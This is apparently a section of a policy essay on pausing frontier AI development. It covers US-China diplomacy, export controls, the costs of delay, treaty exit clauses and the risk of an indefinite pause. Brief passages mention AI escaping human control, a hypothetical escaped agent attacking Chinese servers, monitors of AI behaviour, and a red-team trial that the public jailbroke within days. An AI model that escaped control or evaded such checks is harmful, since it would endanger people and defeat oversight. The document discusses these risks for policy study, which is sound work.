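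Some people reject any restraint that does not include China. On 13 September President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On this view, if the leader pauses and the follower races, the same dangerous systems arrive a few months later in worse hands. This argument is good if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with AI, but weaker if the danger is AI that escapes human control, because an American system of that kind would be no safer than a Chinese one, and the country in front is likely to build it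 first.

Amodei wants democracies to slow down by less than their lead while extending that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and argues that democracies have a substantial lead in it, partly because of export controls.

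America's substantial lead in compute has nevertheless produced only a short lead in public models, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference in other ways, such as better algorithms or copying. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. This is why Amodei also wants limits on distillation and better security in the labs. He admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a leader could hold China back both by slowing down and by guarding its models better.

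The plan depends on US controls on chip exports, and the government has changed its policy on them. According to Brookings, Trump weakened policies meant to impede China's technology and let American companies sell China more advanced chips in return for a share of the revenue. In November his administration tightened the rules again. A company that slowed down because it trusted the controls could lose its lead when the policy next changed.

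A third approach is for the leader to go first and see whether its rival responds. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War make a small public concession, invite the other to match it, and go further only if it did. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts. They did this without a treaty or inspectors. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments had reasons to want fewer of these weapons in the field. In an earlier case, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a ban and then secretly expanded its own programme.

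Anthropic's recent steps could serve as a signal of this kind. Its six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and the company is also moving more than 100 employees from core research to safety, alignment and monitoring, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. But Beijing cannot easily check either step, and a company cannot promise that its government or its American rivals will do the same.

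### Amodei's post of 6 December

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the American AI industry should not pause alone, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China. He thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but said "we should try", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted such an agreement could last.

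Six days earlier, Amodei had called pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. The two statements largely agree on feasibility but differ on whether a pause would be desirable. If China also paused, his first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would count against a global pause as much as an American one. He may have become less sure of those two reasons, but it seems more likely that China was always his main objection, because he had already said in January that he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined.

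Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic than a pause. Democracies would regulate their own companies and constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. The Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reports that he also wants international talks on military uses of AI, such as lethal biological weapons. Press accounts disagree about whether his extra year or two would come from a global pause, as AsiaOne reports, or from the slowdown, as iNews24 does. If iNews24 is right, Amodei is counting on controls strong enough to keep China well below the American pace for years, or on China slowing itself.

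### Is China racing for superintelligence?

On 8 December China responded to Amodei's post by calling for global regulation to keep AI safe, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026). This call does not commit China to a pause, but its tone was friendlier than in September. Amodei's first essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua.

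China has supported international rules on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These initiatives give China influence over future rules without limiting what its own companies develop.

Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence and DeepSeek has long named AGI as its goal, but the Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably buy every chip it could get, though it might also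 fear depending on American suppliers. The public evidence fits a government that wants AI throughout its economy better than one that is staking everything on superintelligence. But Chinese companies have still come within months of the frontier, and they could keep advancing even if the government isn't racing.

Amodei's hope that Beijing will slow itself down has some basis. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Since 2023, Chinese companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules show that Beijing will hold back products, but they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they are not evidence that it will hold back training.

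### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by the start of December and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither side's official account of their May meeting in Beijing explicitly mentioned the two countries' technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more practical dialogue.

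The September meeting in Washington produced the only joint commitments on AI that both governments published. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

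An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful even if both kept racing. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese servers, Beijing would need to learn quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

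In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced that the two countries had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control of AI but no military agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how such an agreement would work.

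The two governments have not agreed in writing to any limits on what either may build. Scher and colleagues propose a six-stage path in which secure channels and exchanges of information come in the second stage, and negotiations on limits begin only in the third.

### Can chip controls go with an offer to cooperate?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the fragile détente.

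Rivals have combined export controls with arms control before. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and the United States signed several arms control treaties with Moscow in that period. But those treaties mostly limited weapons that each side made for itself. With AI, the United States is withholding the same chips that an agreement would count, so China may see a proposed limit on compute as another export control. By agreeing to the limit, China would also be accepting second place, as Japan did under the naval treaty.

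Export controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could register chips at the factory because one Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced ones. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, in which case the controls could work for as long as they are needed. But if the race lasts long enough for China to catch up, China will have a growing stock of chips that inspectors never registered at a foreign factory.

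Export controls would fit better with an offer to cooperate if Washington announced what China could do to have them relaxed. It might allow chip sales to data centres that admit inspectors, in return for a verified limit on training. China would then have a reason to sign, although the extra chips would also help it to exceed the limit quickly if it later left the agreement. Amodei proposes negotiating while keeping the controls in place, so China would gain safety but no chips. That may be enough if Beijing fears losing control of AI as much as he hopes.

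### Countries and models outside the agreement

An agreement that included China would still leave other countries outside. Few of them could train a frontier model, and a newcomer that is far behind would not necessarily end a pause between the leaders. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept to their nuclear test moratorium for 18 months after France exploded its first bomb, though Moscow warned that French tests might force it to resume. Smaller countries that stay out matter more as places where companies under a limit could rent chips, as Chinese companies already do abroad. The members could discourage this by selling chips only to countries that admit inspectors.

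Downloadable models are a harder problem, because nobody can recall the copies. If China joined but its companies kept publishing models up to the agreed limit, anyone outside the agreement could download a model at the limit and improve it through post-training. The agreement would therefore have to restrict publishing as well as training. That would be a real sacrifice for Beijing, since Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI while seeking support in the Global South. The members could offer other countries access to closed models instead, as Plan A does. But a government that can run Kimi on its own chips has little reason to give it up for a service that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

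## How long should a pause last, and what should end it?

Even an agreement that every important country joined would need an end. If the pause is too short, members may resume development with the same dangerous methods, and if it is too long, people go without whatever benefits the stronger models would have brought.

### What does a year of delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Delay would postpone that and the economic gains, and would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might help to control, such as new bioweapons. Existing models would stay in use during a pause on training, so the loss comes from improvements arriving late. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery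 for a fatal illness, because refusing the surgery is also dangerous.

In the simplest version of the argument, people now alive can expect another 40 years on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

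These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but a pause lets safety research lower the risk first. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but whom superintelligence would have saved. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, which is 2 percentage points in the first year. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. An immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so a year's wait loses about 2% of people in expectation. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. The table lists the best waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for other values.

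| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The shorter waits in the table are probably too short. Bostrom gets the 2.5% death rate by assuming that a 20-year-old is as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of the world's population dies in a year. With a realistic death rate in the same formula, the best wait in the 20% example grows from eight months to about a decade.

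The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's calculation includes only people now alive, who lose a great deal if they die before the cure arrives. Future generations would lose almost nothing from a delay, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes, which superintelligence would remove. If future generations count, a year's pause is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by as little as 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 2 points in Bostrom's example. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, and he writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered.

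In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The leaders of a company or government may therefore want a shorter pause than is best for humanity.

### Is standing still safe?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the chance that civilisation survives indefinitely. In their basic model, the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If people stopped forever at a level with any risk, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so that risk first rises with technology and then falls.

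In one worked example, the risk is now 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year for about 25 years before it starts to fall. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden jump ten years ahead would skip a decade of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points.

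The jump is less attractive if only people now alive count, because the most dangerous years come sooner and many people would not live to see the safer ones. It would raise living people's chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next 15 years from about 1.7% to 2.1%. Bostrom's case for speed, by contrast, is stronger when only living people count.

Neither result applies directly to an AI pause, because all technology speeds up or slows down together in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that delaying a dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may reduce risk more, which is the aim of a pause that continues safety research. They also find that speed can help or hurt when the danger comes from developing a technology, which the earlier discussion of overhang called step risk. Speed makes no difference if two experiments are as dangerous when run together as when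 run one after the other. If running them together is more dangerous, slowing down helps, unless governments respond to the greater danger with enough extra caution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more optimistic results assume that governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, objected that countries, however rich, spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. A capability race is a clear example. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all technology for decades, but has little bearing on pausing one field for a year or two.

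### Pause early or late?

An early pause may waste time because researchers have little to study. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists but isn't yet widely deployed, since researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, research at first removes risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate drops to 25% after about four months, and to 5% a year later. The best pause is then about four months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

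Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But in the scenario with a 20% initial risk, launching after 1.3 years still has about a 10% chance of killing everyone, which few people who care about future generations would accept.

An early pause could also make a later one harder to get. If nothing visible comes of it, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop when stopping would help more.

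On the other hand, waiting for the ideal moment to pause means taking all the risks that come before it. Gan points out that a late pause cannot undo those risks, and that lessons learned early can protect every later model. In Gan's model of a pause between rivals, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

In Gan's proposal, a lab puts all its compute into safety research for some months, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway, reaching each milestone that many months late. Since compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can follow that path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves much more for safety research.

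One version of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get nothing for two years, which no private company could easily afford. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, the cheapest version needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years' services.

Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety, or how well lessons from today's models apply to later ones. If they apply badly, an early pause achieves little. Given this uncertainty, several short pauses are better than one long one, because developers can learn from each and decide whether the next should be longer. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. In that version, the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly, provided that the people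 in charge are willing to act on the results.

### How earlier treaties ended

Rivals that want to pause until particular results are in have to agree on which results would end the pause, and they have few examples to copy. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with a specific test for when its purpose had been met. Their exit clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early.

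| Treaty | Intended duration | How a member can or could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
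| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but members have accused one another of violations |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | A year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
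| START, on nuclear weapons, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia and the United States agreed on later treaties |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, renewable for up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | A year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
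| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | A year's notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but no nuclear power has joined |

An exit clause gives a government that has changed its mind an honest way to leave, and it gives the other members some warning. It does not prevent cheating. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme instead of leaving the Biological Weapons Convention.

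### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it.
- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a state can still get out if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
- *Precedent*: similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

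Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared it less would presumably care more about their freedom to leave the agreement. Finke grades expert consensus and technical milestones together, as two ways to judge whether people are prepared for stronger AI.

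| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal with notice | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expert consensus or technical milestones | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

If a pause ends on a fixed date, anyone can tell when it is over, but it ends whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to restart, and interested parties know when to lobby.

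**Withdrawal with notice** protects members against a rival outside the agreement. Finke imagines such a country buying enough chips to match the leaders and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction plan for a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier data centre in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, so that members who give notice when construction starts can resume training by the time the outsider can start. This notice period is fairly short, since about 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required a longer one.

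Four months may still be too long if the outsider can rent existing data centres. The clause also lets each major power end the whole pause by leaving, since neither China nor the United States would be likely to keep holding back after the other had left. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty makes leaving much harder, but that may make governments less willing to sign it.

**Expert consensus** is one of the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Finke describes a council of experts that would estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The limit would end if keeping it no longer made people substantially safer. But a government would be giving the council the power to decide, and it might be more or less cautious than the council, or worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI. It might be more willing to let experts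 decide narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a particular technical problem.

A stricter condition could require developers to reach **technical milestones** before a pause ends. They might have to prove mathematically that a system cannot cause certain harms, explain its outputs using concepts people can identify inside it, or show that it resists attack. Pachocki's proposed monitor for AI behaviour would be a similar milestone.

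A system can pass such a test too easily. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. The system would have met a milestone of 3,000 hours without a complete success, but when the challenge was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten questions within five days. Finke also stresses that none of these milestones would be enough alone.

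### A fixed period to work out the conditions

Finke recommends agreeing on the limit first, since nobody can yet write a good exit condition. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out exit conditions that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. These conditions would then need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, though Finke would drop this clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

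Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to research on the ozone layer but set no binding limits on emissions. The Montreal Protocol added those limits two years later. AI is developing too fast to wait for limits, so Finke would impose them at once and leave only the exit conditions for later.

Five years is much longer than the 18.9 months for which Gan's agreement between a leader and a follower stays stable. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Finke has in mind a cap on training compute, and AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. This continued progress makes five years easier to accept, but the danger could also keep growing while the organisation did its work.

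The final vote is another weakness, because a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement could let a smaller group of members decide, but a great power that is outvoted could still withdraw.

### Ending too soon or never ending

A pause can expire before it achieves its purpose, as Eisenhower's promise not to test nuclear weapons did at the end of 1959.

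The opposite fear is that a pause will never end. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that became indefinite bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany's government suspended plans to keep nuclear plants running longer, at first for three months. Parliament then voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

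In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. The wide range suggests personal judgement more than calculation. Germany gave up nuclear power while other countries kept theirs, but a tightly enforced global ban on AI would leave nowhere for development to continue, so Bostrom thinks such a ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. By contrast, a pause by one company alone ends as soon as a competitor catches up.

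Bostrom also describes how a global ban might continue without anyone planning it. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and they could postpone the restart each time the date arrived. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion might have no competitors.

Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive over time. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one or two after eight years. Inspectors would then have to watch individual computers, or governments would have to suppress the research that makes training cheaper. Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny.

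One reader replied to Barnett that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but that campaigning for a pause carried little risk of tyranny. The reader suggested that experts could study the problem during a pause and approve particular kinds of AI as they became safe. Barnett accepted that a brief pause might be beneficial. But another participant in the 2023 debate used "pause" as shorthand for an indefinite global one, so at least one person held the position Barnett was arguing against.

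The danger of oppressive enforcement grows with the length of the pause. During a pause of a year or two, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, so the objection about policing individual computers would hardly apply, but it would be hard to answer if the pause lasted a decade.

If the limit expires unless every member renews it, one government can end it, but if it continues until every member agrees to end it, one government can prolong it until the others lose patience and withdraw. For a first agreement, an end date within a year or two is probably safer, because governments would sign more readily and could see whether the time was useful before committing to more. Finke expects members to relax a compute limit in steps. If they failed to agree on a renewal, the limit could rise by one step instead of ending, so that a failed vote would not restart the race at full speed.
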